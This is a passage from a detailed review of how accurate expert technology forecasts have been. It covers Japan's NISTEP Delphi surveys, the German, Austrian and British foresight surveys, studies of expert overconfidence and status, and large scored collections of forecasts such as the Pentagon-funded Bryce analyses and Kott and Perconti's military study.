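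Cuhls objected to judging the surveys by counting the forecasts that came true, because officials use the forecasts to decide what to support. If a ministry reads a forecast and stops funding the technology, it has made good use of the survey, but the topic is counted as a failure. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In 1972 government ministries used the Delphi results to encourage companies to invest in fax machines. Cuhls is right that a survey can be useful even when its dates are wrong. But companies and ministries that rely on the dates still need to know whether they tend to be too early, and the counts are the best evidence Japan has of that.

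### Where forecasts failed and why

Realisation rates in the 1996 grading varied widely between fields. The first figure in each cell is the rate for full realisation, and the second includes partial realisation.

| Field | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 34% / 65% | 42% / 64% |
| Space | 35% / 57% | 44% / 94% |
| Health and medical care | 19% / 82% | 17% / 83% |
| Transport | 10% / 25% | 5% / 40% |
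| Energy | 13% / 25% | 14% / 24% |

Most medical topics were only partly realised, so medicine ranks near the top if those topics count as successes and well down the list if they don't. Energy and transport did badly on both measures. These fields need expensive equipment and long construction times, and their products often compete with something cheap that already works. Many space projects were national programmes, so governments could do much to make the forecasts come true.

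NISTEP's subcommittees also recorded why topics had failed, most often citing technical problems, followed by cost, social obstacles and lack of need. The energy topics in the second survey show how much forecasts depend on the mood of the time. The agency ran that survey soon after the oil crisis, and the panel expected many substitutes for oil, such as liquid fuel from coal. Then oil prices settled, and the substitutes were too expensive.

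These verdicts only partly support Tichy's view that experts underestimate the obstacles to practical use and adoption. In medicine, according to Yokoo, graders blamed technical difficulty for more than three-quarters of the failures, so specialists had misjudged the part of the problem they knew best. However, the graders were technical experts themselves and may have noticed technical obstacles more readily than commercial ones.

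Some forecasts failed because another technology did the same job. The fifth survey's panel expected an international network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) to reach almost every country by 2004, and car navigation based on optical-fibre gyroscopes to be in wide use by the same year. Both had lost out to alternatives by 2009. Engineers who know one technology well may overrate it compared with those that others are developing. The panels were better at foreseeing what people would want to do than which technology they would use to do it. Every survey from 1971 on included topics on exchanging information, booking travel or buying goods through a network, although none of the early ones used the word "internet".

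### Dates that keep moving

Topics that appear in more than one survey allow a different test, which does not require anyone to judge whether a forecast came true. If a panel's forecasts are sound, new information should move the dates earlier about as often as later. A topic expected in fifteen years should, on average, be expected in about ten when the next survey is held five years later.

From the second survey to the sixth, the panels consistently expected a treatment that stops cancer from spreading to be fifteen to seventeen years away. The second survey's panel expected one in 1993, sixteen years ahead. The third survey gave 1999, the fourth 2002, the fifth 2007 and the sixth 2013. Where two fields gave different answers, these are the earlier dates. In 2010 the panel expected a suitable drug by 2023 and its general use in clinics by 2032.

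Forecasts across the whole materials field slipped in much the same way. The fifth and sixth surveys shared 51 materials topics with the same wording. Between the two surveys, the median forecast date moved later for 49 of them, stayed the same for one and moved earlier for one. The average shift was 5.8 years, slightly more than the five years between the surveys, so the typical development seemed no closer than before. The dates slipped even though NISTEP had changed the meaning of realisation from "in Japan" to "anywhere in the world", which should have made them earlier.

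This is stronger evidence of optimism than the realisation rates are, because generous grading cannot explain it. But it covers only one field over one interval, and the early 1990s were a poor time for Japanese industry. Budget cuts that affected many of the topics at once may have caused some of the delay.

### Respondents with the most expertise

In the sixth survey, NISTEP compared respondents who rated their expertise as high with all respondents, across 1,027 topics. The high-expertise group gave earlier dates in all 14 fields. Its average date was 2010.8, against 2012.3 for all respondents, a gap of 1.5 years. The gap ranged from 0.5 years in information to 2.4 in life science. Because the figure for all respondents includes the high-expertise group, the gap between that group and the remaining respondents was slightly larger.

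The direction of the gap matches Tichy's finding that the best-informed experts in European surveys were the most optimistic. The gap was modest, at about a tenth of the time the panel expected to wait, and the middle half of the answers on a typical topic spanned 8.2 years.

A financial stake may not have caused the gap either. In life science, where the gap was largest, 14% of respondents worked for companies. In information, where it was smallest, 61% did, but in electronics 56% did and the gap was 2.1 years. These figures give little support to the idea that company employees were mainly responsible. They do not rule out self-interest, because university researchers can also depend on grants or become attached to their subject.

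The experts may know of unpublished results, so their earlier dates are not necessarily less accurate. NISTEP compared the groups' forecasts with each other and not with what later happened, so the older audits offer only indirect evidence of which group was more accurate. If most topics arrive after their median dates, as the strict counts and the shifting materials dates suggest, the experts' dates were less accurate than the panel's. If partial realisation counts, however, the experts may have been more accurate.

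In a Japanese study from the same year, *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) examined the fifth survey, whose respondents included specialists and people with less expertise. They concluded that using only experts would make the survey more reliable. But they published only five years after a survey that looked ahead to 2020, so few of its topics had come due, and they could not have based a general verdict on accuracy. Their conclusion is compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent conflict, because specialists can give consistent, well-informed answers that are all a year or two too early. An organiser who invites only experts should expect earlier dates.

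Repeating the questions had the opposite effect. In the sixth survey, dates in the second round were on average 0.72 years later than in the first, and the range between the quartiles shrank by about a quarter. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that repetition in the tenth survey moved the median for about a fifth of topics, usually to a date two or three years later. If the first answers were too early, the second round made them slightly less optimistic. Sackman had feared that sceptics would drop out between rounds, but any such dropout had too little effect to make the dates earlier.

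### Developments that came early

The panels were also sometimes too cautious, and the best-known example is cloning. In the sixth survey, the experts expected scientists to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell in 2015. In February 1997, two months after the second questionnaire went out, a Scottish team announced that it had cloned a sheep called Dolly this way, eighteen years ahead of the forecast. Dolly was born in July 1996, before NISTEP sent out the first questionnaire, so the team already knew it was possible when experts elsewhere were making their forecasts.

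The 1971 panel had come closer, expecting a way to produce identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. Another 25 years of research had made the experts more cautious about cloning, just before it succeeded. Yokoo thought the Dolly forecast showed a typical weakness of Delphi surveys, because a median hides the few people who expect a breakthrough soon.

Many other life-science developments happened earlier than forecast. The fifth survey had 46 life-science topics with forecast dates after 2010, and by the end of 2009 the graders judged that 29 of them had already happened fully or partly. Across all fields, they listed 13 topics that had happened more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. In energy and space, only one or two long-range topics happened early.

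The count of these cautious errors depends on partly realised topics as heavily as the count of successes does. All 13 topics that arrived early were only partly realised. They included a direct link between brain and computer, expected in 2020, and artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process, expected in 2017. The 1996 graders had been generous too. They listed data from probes near Uranus, Neptune and Pluto as an early success of the second survey, although no probe reached Pluto until 2015. They also counted the translation of English documents as achieved early, about two decades before translation programs became fluent. A stricter grader would find fewer early arrivals as well as fewer successes, and the remaining errors would lean more towards optimism.

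Some surveys left out important developments. *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) found 14 topics that mentioned AI in the fifth survey, one in the eighth and none in the ninth, published in 2010, just as interest in the field was reviving. The number then rose to 6, 29 and 44 in the next three surveys. The search would have missed topics that described AI in other words, but the pattern suggests that organisers chose topics that were in favour at the time. Auditors grade only the developments that a survey asked about, so leaving AI out in 2010 did not lower the survey's score.

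## European surveys and the test of self-rated expertise, 1993 to 2011

For almost two decades Japan was the only country that regularly asked thousands of experts to predict when future technologies would arrive. European governments adopted the method in the early 1990s. Researchers used the German and Austrian surveys to compare company experts with university experts who claimed the same level of knowledge. A later audit of the British survey examined whether experts had exaggerated on purpose. Psychologists and ecologists also tested experts on questions with known answers, to measure their accuracy without waiting twenty years.

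### Why European governments copied Japan

Outside Japan, Delphi surveys largely fell out of use after Sackman's criticism, according to Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*. Japan's success in the 1980s revived interest. Europeans feared Japan as a competitor and admired its scientists' skill at learning from other countries, and its national surveys seemed to explain part of its success. In 1984 Ben Martin and John Irvine, of the British research unit SPRU, reviewed foreign forecasting programmes for their government. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) names their work as one of the main origins of the British programme.

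After the nuclear accidents at Harrisburg and Chernobyl, debate about technology in Germany had concentrated on its dangers. Cuhls and colleagues write that researchers also wanted the survey to bring some attention to its opportunities. A survey meant to encourage a positive view of technology may attract optimistic respondents, or at least include optimistic questions.

Germany repeated Japan's survey first, followed by Britain, France and South Korea. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research ran the German survey for the federal research ministry. It later ran a second large survey, Delphi '98, which *Foresight in Germany* describes as more focused on German needs. Delphi '98 repeated some questions from about five years earlier, and *Comparison of the Assessments between Delphi '98 and Former Studies* (Cuhls, Blind and Grupp, 2002) compares the two sets of answers.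 Such a comparison can show whether experts changed their minds, but not whether their earlier forecasts were right.

The Austrian survey was smaller and more selective. Its organisers questioned 1,127 people from science, business, public administration and user groups in two rounds, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Delphi Austria*. The questionnaire covered nearly 300 technical and organisational innovations expected to matter over the next fifteen years, in seven fields that included new materials, organic food and transport. The organisers sought areas in which Austrian companies or institutes could lead the world.

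### Who was the most optimistic

Tichy used the German survey of 1993 and the Austrian survey of 1998 to ask whether organisers should rely on top specialists or also include people who know less about a subject. Respondents to both surveys had rated their own knowledge, and the more knowledge they claimed, the more optimistic they were. Japan's sixth survey had shown the same pattern, with a gap of 1.5 years between the self-rated specialists and all respondents.

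Among respondents who rated their own expertise highest, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised, how innovative it was, and whether it offered a chance of economic leadership. On leadership, respondents were judging themselves as well as the technology, since a metallurgist asked whether Austria can lead in special metals is partly assessing his own employer.

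The optimism was stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. This supports Tichy's explanation that specialists underestimate practical obstacles, because budgets, habits and people who would lose by the change are more likely than technical problems to delay a modest improvement or a new way of organising work. The specialists' confidence is more noticeable because the Austrian respondents as a whole, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, had some doubts about whether organisational innovations were feasible.

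However, like NISTEP, Tichy compared groups of respondents with each other rather than with what later happened. He wrote in 2002, when most of the forecast dates were still in the future. If specialists expected a development in 2008, everyone else expected it in 2011, and it arrived in 2007, the specialists would have been both more optimistic and more accurate. Tichy showed that specialists were more optimistic than other respondents, but he inferred the "over-optimism" in his title.

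The comparison between employers best supports that inference. If people gave earlier dates only because they knew more, those with the same top rating should give similar dates wherever they worked. Business experts may have known about products in development that professors had not heard of, but comparing people by employer is still a more direct test than comparing whole fields, as the Japanese figures do.

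He recommended that organisers mix experts of different grades, with different kinds of knowledge and different employers. He still considered self-rating a suitable way to select experts, and thought large Delphi surveys were better than small panels of specialists in one respect, because they could include such a mixture. Mixing helps if the specialists' dates are too early, but it makes the forecast worse if their dates are earlier than other people's because they know more. A mixed panel can still be too optimistic, as Japan's were on the strict count.

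Specialists may also have a disproportionate influence on the final result. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien*, a German study from 2001, used individual answers to more than 1,000 Delphi '98 items to test how expertise affects behaviour between rounds. In most of the twelve fields, people with less expertise were less likely to answer the second questionnaire. Those with more expertise were less willing to move towards the average answer. If Tichy is right about who is most optimistic, both tendencies would make the final predicted dates earlier. In Japan's sixth survey, though, the dates became slightly later between rounds, so other influences can outweigh these tendencies.

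### What had happened to the British forecasts by 2006

Britain's Technology Foresight programme began in 1994. Britain carried out only about 5% of the world's science, so the government wanted to concentrate public money on the most useful areas, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997). Fifteen panels covered sectors from chemicals to retailing, and each had to include a Delphi survey in its work. Thousands of people gave their views on statements such as "word accuracy of continuous handwriting recognition systems is better than 99%".

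Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, audited three of the fifteen panels. Their experts had expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had by 2006. If the forecast dates had been well-judged medians, about half of the statements due by 2004, or a third of the whole list, should have come true by then, and more by 2006.

The forecasts covered only about ten years. Many developments due within a decade are already in laboratories or company plans, so insiders should have a large advantage in predicting when they will arrive. A miss at this range therefore counts more against insiders than a miss over thirty years. Japan's first survey looks much better on the topics it expected by 1980, but its graders checked sixteen years after that date and Brandes checked after two years, so the comparison can't show which country's experts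 were better.

The usual grading problems also apply. The handwriting statement gives a percentage but doesn't specify whose handwriting the system must read. Another British forecast was for the "widespread use of intelligent road crossing to aid traffic flow", and graders could disagree about what counts as "widespread" or "intelligent". Three panels are also a small sample of the programme.

### Sincere optimism or strategic gaming

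Brandes considered two explanations for the early dates. The experts may have sincerely believed them, or they may have given insincere answers to attract money to their own fields.

British experts had a reason to do this, because the programme aimed partly to influence how the government funded research. In May 1995 the government launched the Foresight Challenge, which offered £40 million over three years for joint projects between universities and industry on the programme's priorities. The first round attracted more than 500 applications, and the government could fund only 24. An older scheme, LINK, also began to fund only the programme's priorities. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology noted that absence from the priority lists appeared to be a "fatal handicap" for some areas, such as nanotechnology, in competing for support.

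Other facts make gaming less likely to be the main cause. The government launched the Foresight Challenge in the year the panels published their reports, so many respondents may not have known about it when they answered. The panels made little use of the Delphi results, and one respondent among thousands could hardly change them. Predicting an early date also might not help an expert win a grant, because a technology that industry is about to deliver anyway doesn't need public money. The expert might do better to call the technology vital and place it several years away.

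Tichy found that business experts in Germany and Austria were more optimistic than academics, who usually depend more on public research grants. This counts against grant-seeking as the main cause of the optimism there, because experts who exaggerate to win grants should be most optimistic where they depend on them most. The finding doesn't rule out other motives among business experts, such as encouraging investors or future customers.

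A survey organiser could test for gaming by asking similar experts the same questions in two versions of a survey, one linked to funding and one not. If the dates were earlier in the version linked to funding, the experts were probably exaggerating. The organiser could also pay experts for accuracy, which would give them a reason to report what they believe. Sincere optimists would still give early dates. A third test would compare the experts' answers with their private decisions. If a company forecasts a product for 2000 but plans its own factory for 2006, it does not believe its forecast.

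Interviews after the event offer weaker evidence. In 1977 Kreling questioned contributors to a survey unrelated to the British programme and found them disillusioned with the forecasts they had made in 1969. They would have had little reason to feel let down if they had deliberately made those forecasts too optimistic, so their reaction suggests that sincere optimism can produce forecasts that are much too early.

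Haste may also have made the British answers worse. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, complained of "exceptionally tight timetables" and inadequate briefing about the panels' purpose. Rushed people make more mistakes, but those mistakes need not be mostly in one direction. They could be if people with little time imagine the technology working without considering what might delay it.

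Most surveys did not collect the information needed to choose between these explanations. *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) examined the procedure of surveys that averaged about 2,000 participants and had up to about 450 items. It found that organisers rarely asked for the reasons behind an answer, which can at least show whether an expert has considered cost, regulation and rival products. When they did, there were problems with how they summarised the reasons and showed them to the panel. There were also faults in how they summarised the numbers between rounds and reported the final ones. Gordon and Helmer had asked for reasons in 1964, so the larger surveys were a step back in this respect.

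Belton and colleagues suspected that politics was behind these weaknesses, because organisers had aims other than accuracy and needed to show that many experts had taken part. Belton and colleagues assessed the surveys' procedures but did not check whether the forecasts came true. The Delphi survey was one of the most controversial parts of the British programme. Its critics thought that it took far more time and money than it was worth, and the second round of the programme did not include one.

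Both explanations suggest that someone who only needs a date should add some years to the experts' answer. The difference matters to survey designers because rewards for accuracy could reduce gaming but would do much less to change the answers of experts who already believe what they say.

### Do experts give better ranges?

National surveys usually asked each expert for a single date rather than a range, so they reveal little about overconfidence. In 2002 the psychologists McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv tested for it with 43 information technology professionals, many from companies such as Hewlett-Packard and IBM, and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (*Overconfidence in interval estimates*, 2008). Everyone answered 20 questions about the technology industry and 20 about the university. Each group was expert on one set and novice on the other, so differences in age or education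 could not easily explain the results.

For every question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. They were told to expect about four misses in 40. Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of American households with an internet connection in February 2002 (60%). Both groups were badly overconfident on these questions. The experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

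The experts did know more. The midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, which should have produced more hits, but their ranges were also narrower, which produced fewer. If t is the true value, m the midpoint of a range and g its width, the range contains the truth when

|t − m| ≤ g/2

If an expert's error and range are both half the size of a novice's, the expert's range will contain the true figure no more often. Suppose the true figure is 50%. A novice answers 60–100%, which misses because the midpoint is 30 points too high and the range extends only 20 points either side. An expert answers 55–75% and also misses, but the midpoint is only 15 points too high, so the answer is still more useful to someone who needs a single figure.

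The other half of the questions asked for quantities, such as the number of personal computers shipped in a year. On these, the experts did somewhat better, with a hit rate of 43% against the novices' 36%. Their ranges were better centred but no narrower. McKenzie and colleagues thought the students had struggled to make their ranges wide enough for industry figures in the billions, and expected that experts and novices would usually have equal hit rates.

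In a second experiment, 136 other students predicted how the two groups had done on the percentage questions. They correctly expected the experts' ranges to be narrower and closer to the truth, but they thought these ranges would contain the right answer about 75% of the time, when the real figure was 44%. For novices they guessed 48%, much closer to the actual 41%. People who consult experts may therefore trust their ranges far too much. The students made the same mistake about fellow students answering questions about their own university, so experts may also overrate other experts' ranges.

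One likely reason is that people can see at once how narrow a range is but must wait to find out whether it was right. An engineer who says "between 2031 and 2034" sounds better informed than one who says "between 2028 and 2050", and may win the contract before anyone can check the forecast. Even then, it would take many such forecasts to show that the ranges were generally too narrow.

Most of these questions were about facts that someone already knew, so the result does not automatically apply to forecasts. Earlier work that McKenzie and colleagues reviewed is closer to forecasting. In a 2003 study of exchange rates, professionals predicted the direction and size of movements better than amateurs did, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the later rate only 40–56% of the time. An American manufacturer planned a factory using its marketing staff's range for future sales, but sales exceeded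 the top of the range and the factory could not meet the demand. The staff were overconfident in their range even though they underestimated sales.

Training may help more than expertise. After researchers trained some auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, the auditors' 98% confidence ranges contained the true value 93% of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials and found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident, despite strong incentives to be accurate. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

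### Status and accuracy among scientists

Survey organisers looking for the most accurate experts usually rely on reputation or on the experts' view of themselves. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested both in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience.

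The participants briefly described their training and work, then privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on questions about their field. In each workshop, they then answered five to ten questions with known answers, drawn from sources such as unpublished experiments and official databases. They gave their estimates, saw everyone's answers and usually discussed them, then estimated again in private.

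Workshop participants largely agreed on who would do well. Across all workshops, the correlation between people's marks for themselves and the average mark from their peers was 0.85, and was high even among people who had never met. Most participants marked themselves slightly lower than their peers marked them. Financial forecasters seem to be less modest. Menkhoff found in *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* that they moderately overrated their performance relative to their peers, though those with more experience did so less.

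The marks predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation between a person's status and the accuracy of their answers ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in the first round and from −0.12 to 0.47 in the second. None of these correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

The results do not rule out a small advantage for the better-regarded people. Each correlation came from 13 to 25 people, and in a group of 20 a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The better-regarded people were more accurate in four of the six groups in the first round and in five in the second. Weighted by group size, the average correlation is about 0.18 in their favour in both rounds, which is borderline significant. Even if that figure is right, status explains only about 3% of the differences in accuracy.

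This complicates Tichy's support for self-rating. People's ratings of their own expertise match their colleagues' opinions of them, so an organiser can use self-ratings to find respected specialists without asking their colleagues. But those specialists may be hardly more accurate than other professionals.

Everyone in these workshops had some connection with the field, so the comparison did not include the general public. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate. Together the two studies fit Armstrong's conclusion that some expertise improves forecasts but more adds little.

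Average accuracy improved in all six workshops after people had seen and discussed the first answers. The group's average was then about as accurate as its most highly regarded member, or more so. RAND's experiments had more often found that face-to-face discussion made estimates worse, but these workshops had a trained facilitator and kept the estimates private. Several of the most experienced frog biologists improved substantially once they had clarified the questions and considered other opinions. The specialists in Delphi '98, who had been reluctant to move towards the average, might have been more willing if they had seen good reasons as well as other people's dates.

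### Correcting the date and the range separately

Someone who receives a forecast from specialists has to correct both the central date and the range around it. Suppose a panel expects a new kind of battery in 2035 and is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2033 and 2037. Brandes's audit and the strict counts from Japan give some reason to move the central date later, though it is hard to say how far. The gap between specialists and other respondents in Japan was only a year or two, but that leaves out any error the two groups shared, and the British dates seem to have been further off.

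The range needs a larger correction. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth 44% of the time must be about 2.8 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The panel's four-year range would grow to about eleven years, from roughly 2029 to 2041 if the central date is left unchanged. That multiplier comes from questions about percentages and may be wrong for batteries. Novices' ranges were just as unreliable, so asking them instead would not remove the need for a correction. The wider range also makes an early arrival more plausible, which matters to a company that would lose its market if a rival had the battery ready in 2030.

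## Large collections of scored forecasts, 2002 to 2019

An audit of a single panel that did badly can't show whether the fault lies with the forecasters, the method, the field or the decade. Japan's energy experts, for instance, may have failed in the 1970s because energy is hard to forecast or because the oil crisis had just upset expectations. Researchers can address this problem by collecting forecasts from many documents, grading them all by the same rule, and comparing fields, methods and horizons (the number of years between making a forecast and its due date). Wise had done this for predictions from before 1940, and after 2000 several researchers did it for more recent ones. But the forecasters in a pooled collection answered different questions, so one group may look better only because its questions were easier.

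### The Pentagon's collection

To compare new forecasting methods with old ones, the US Department of Defense hired the Tauri Group, a consultancy later called Bryce, to measure how accurate past technology forecasts had been. The group first verified 310 forecasts, then extended the collection. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the extension drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 academic, industry and government documents. Analysts considered 2,092 of them specific enough to assess and could check 1,055 against later evidence.

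The first stage led to a journal article by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year. A device predicted in 1990 to appear in 2000, for example, had to appear between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the article's success rates as 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Of the nine features that Fye and colleagues tested, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

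Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, produced the most accurate forecasts. Forecasts gathered from experts included the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. That fits Tichy's view that specialists know what is possible but underestimate the obstacles. However, predicting whether something will happen is an easy test, because a forecast passes even if the event arrives twenty years late. Fye and colleagues also compared methods rather than insiders and outsiders, so an engineer's forecast counts as quantitative if she extends a trend line in her own field.

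In 2018 the same consultancy repeated the exercise for forecasts of ten years or more, including forecasts of population and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and verified 435. After she removed 12 with extreme timing errors, the main methods compared as follows:

| Method | Forecasts | Happened within the 30% window | Happened at all | Average timing, if it happened |
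|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 0.6 years later than forecast |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 0.4 years earlier |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 1.4 years earlier |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 31% | 50% | 0.8 years earlier |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 6.3 years earlier |

This time experts came last on "whether" as well as "when". But nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, so the bottom row mostly scores RAND's panels again. Gordon's own review had counted 13 of 18 forecasts from that study as on target, while about one in six passed under Mullins's rule.

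The success rate for quantitative trends, in the top row, also depends heavily on NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which had 19 successes out of 28. Without that document, the rate falls to about 37%, no better than for models. NASA was forecasting its own field, so the best and the worst results both include forecasts by insiders. Working from measured trends may have helped NASA, but it also ran many of the programmes it was forecasting.

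### Why early and late errors seemed to balance

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. The national surveys in Japan and Britain, however, suggest that experts usually expect developments too soon.

Most of the conflict comes from how the analysts measured timing. They could calculate an error only for events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's collection. If half of those events came late, then those 118 and the 187 forecasts without a date of arrival make 305 of the 423, or 72%, late or unfulfilled. That figure somewhat overstates the optimism, because some of the 187 predicted that a situation would continue, and the analysts did not look for a later date when these failed.

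The effect is clearest for the 1964 panels, which look cautious if judged only by the 19 events that happened. Those events occurred about six years earlier than forecast on average, but another 39 had not happened.

Vague wording also made some technologies appear to have arrived early. The 1964 study predicted that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. Mullins's analysts matched this to the bazooka, introduced in 1942, and recorded the forecast as 42 years too late. They suspected that they had misread it, and Mullins left it out of the statistics along with 11 others.

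The forecasters may have been more optimistic than the verified forecasts suggest. The analysts verified only about half of the usable forecasts in the Pentagon's collection and 57% in the later one. Failed forecasts may have been harder to verify, because a product that never reaches the market may leave no press reports or sales figures to check.

Forecast horizons explain less of the conflict. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, whereas Japan's panels looked up to thirty years ahead. However, the British experts were too optimistic over about ten years, and Mullins found balanced errors even with the longest forecasts included. Grading doesn't explain the conflict either, since Japan's "partly realised" verdicts made its panels look less optimistic. The mixture of forecasters could matter more. Both collections included documents by planners and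 analysts who did not build the technology. These outsiders' errors may have been balanced, so a balanced average for the whole group doesn't show that insiders were free of optimism.

### Futurists' lists for 2000 and 2025

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. They were outsiders to most of the fields on the list, which ranged from computing to medicine.

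In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific backgrounds grade the list. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 increasingly bad misses. About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

Under this rule, a forecast with seven scores of 2 and one of 3 would fail, although seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. A forecast with four scores of 1 and four of 3 would pass, although half the judges thought it had not happened. The judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, so 45% is a rough figure.

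The share of forecasts that came true is still far below what Kahn and Wiener expected, and no plausible change in the grading would close the gap. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they meant this literally. Kahn and Wiener also gave a second list of "less likely" developments, with odds from about 17% to 83%, so each item on the main list should have had a chance above 83%, and at least 83 of the 100 should have come true.

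Accuracy varied widely between the nine fields on the list. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. The judges gave high ratings to the forecasts of widespread computer use in business and of satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives were among the least accurate. Albright's explanation was that capability in computing and communications was already rising steadily, and cost falling, by 1967, so forecasters could project the trend.

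In 1997 three outsiders, the futurists Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines, published *2025*, a book of forecasts for a year that has now arrived. They had prepared it for 18 sponsoring organisations. It contained 107 general forecasts, 83 of which they called highly probable. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Hines graded the forecasts himself. Of the first 36, he rated two as already happening, one as coming soon, 23 as on track and 10 as needing a boost.

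Hines's "on track" ratings often proved generous. He gave one to a forecast that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level, although he acknowledged that existing trends would not achieve this. In the early 2020s, energy use per person in the United States was still about 80% of its 1990 level. He also gave the rating to forecasts that online voting would be universal and that factory-built houses would be the norm in advanced countries. Neither had happened by the end of 2025, though effective machine translation, which he also rated "on track", had arrived.

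At the end of 2025, when the book's forecasts had come due, Skran checked only those in its chapter on space. The review, *2025 book*, was written for the National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement. The International Space Station was complete in 2011, two years ahead of the forecast. The book also forecast a space plane in 2017, a Moon base in 2020 and a crewed expedition to Mars's moon Phobos in 2024, none of which happened. It forecast about 250 rocket launches in 2025, close to the actual total of roughly 300, but it expected most of the growth in the 2000s, whereas launches hardly increased until about 2020.

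Skran thought Coates and his colleagues had assumed that governments would keep paying for new projects after a big programme ended. Their distance from the industry did not protect them from a mistake that RAND's space panel had also made in 1964. One chapter and a co-author's interim marks are not enough to score the whole book fairly.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the best results for long-range forecasts. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 or, in a few cases, 2025. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by Ralph Peters, a former Army intelligence officer.

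Ten senior Army scientists marked the statements from 0 to 1, and at least four of them marked each one. A system earned full marks if someone, anywhere in the world, had built it by 2020 and had proved it in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The average mark was 0.76. The 38 statements about information, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

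The gap between this result and the 14% success rate in the Pentagon's collection is partly due to the scoring rules. If Kott and Perconti's sources expected a system in 2020, the forecast scored full marks even if the system had appeared in 2005. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1995 would have failed unless the system arrived within seven and a half years of 2020. The scientists also judged only whether a system existed, not whether armies used it widely.

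Some forecasts on the list were easy to get right. O'Hanlon published a forecast in 2000 that a drone would carry a laser designator, though US forces had already fitted designators to drones in 1999, during the Kosovo war. Other forecasts contradicted each other. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on air or ground platforms, so one of the two was almost certain to be right. But Kott and Perconti made the test harder by deleting caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made".

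The graders were insiders judging progress in their own profession in 2018, before the forecasts were due. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti again put accuracy at 76% or better. They had acknowledged in 2018 that their method ignored technologies nobody on the list had foreseen, which could matter more to an army than a false alarm. They also declined to compare the five sources, so the study doesn't show whether the officers did better than the journalist.

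### How much do poor records undermine these studies?

Muehlhauser wrote that the studies by Fye, Albright, and Kott and Perconti, among others, had the same faults he had found in old forecasts. He had commissioned Mullins's follow-up to get better evidence, but found it hard to learn from too.

His criticism weakens the overall success rates most. The figures of 14%, 45% and 76% cannot be averaged into a general accuracy rate for long-range forecasting, because they come from different questions and rules, and the forecasts were not a random sample of all those made.

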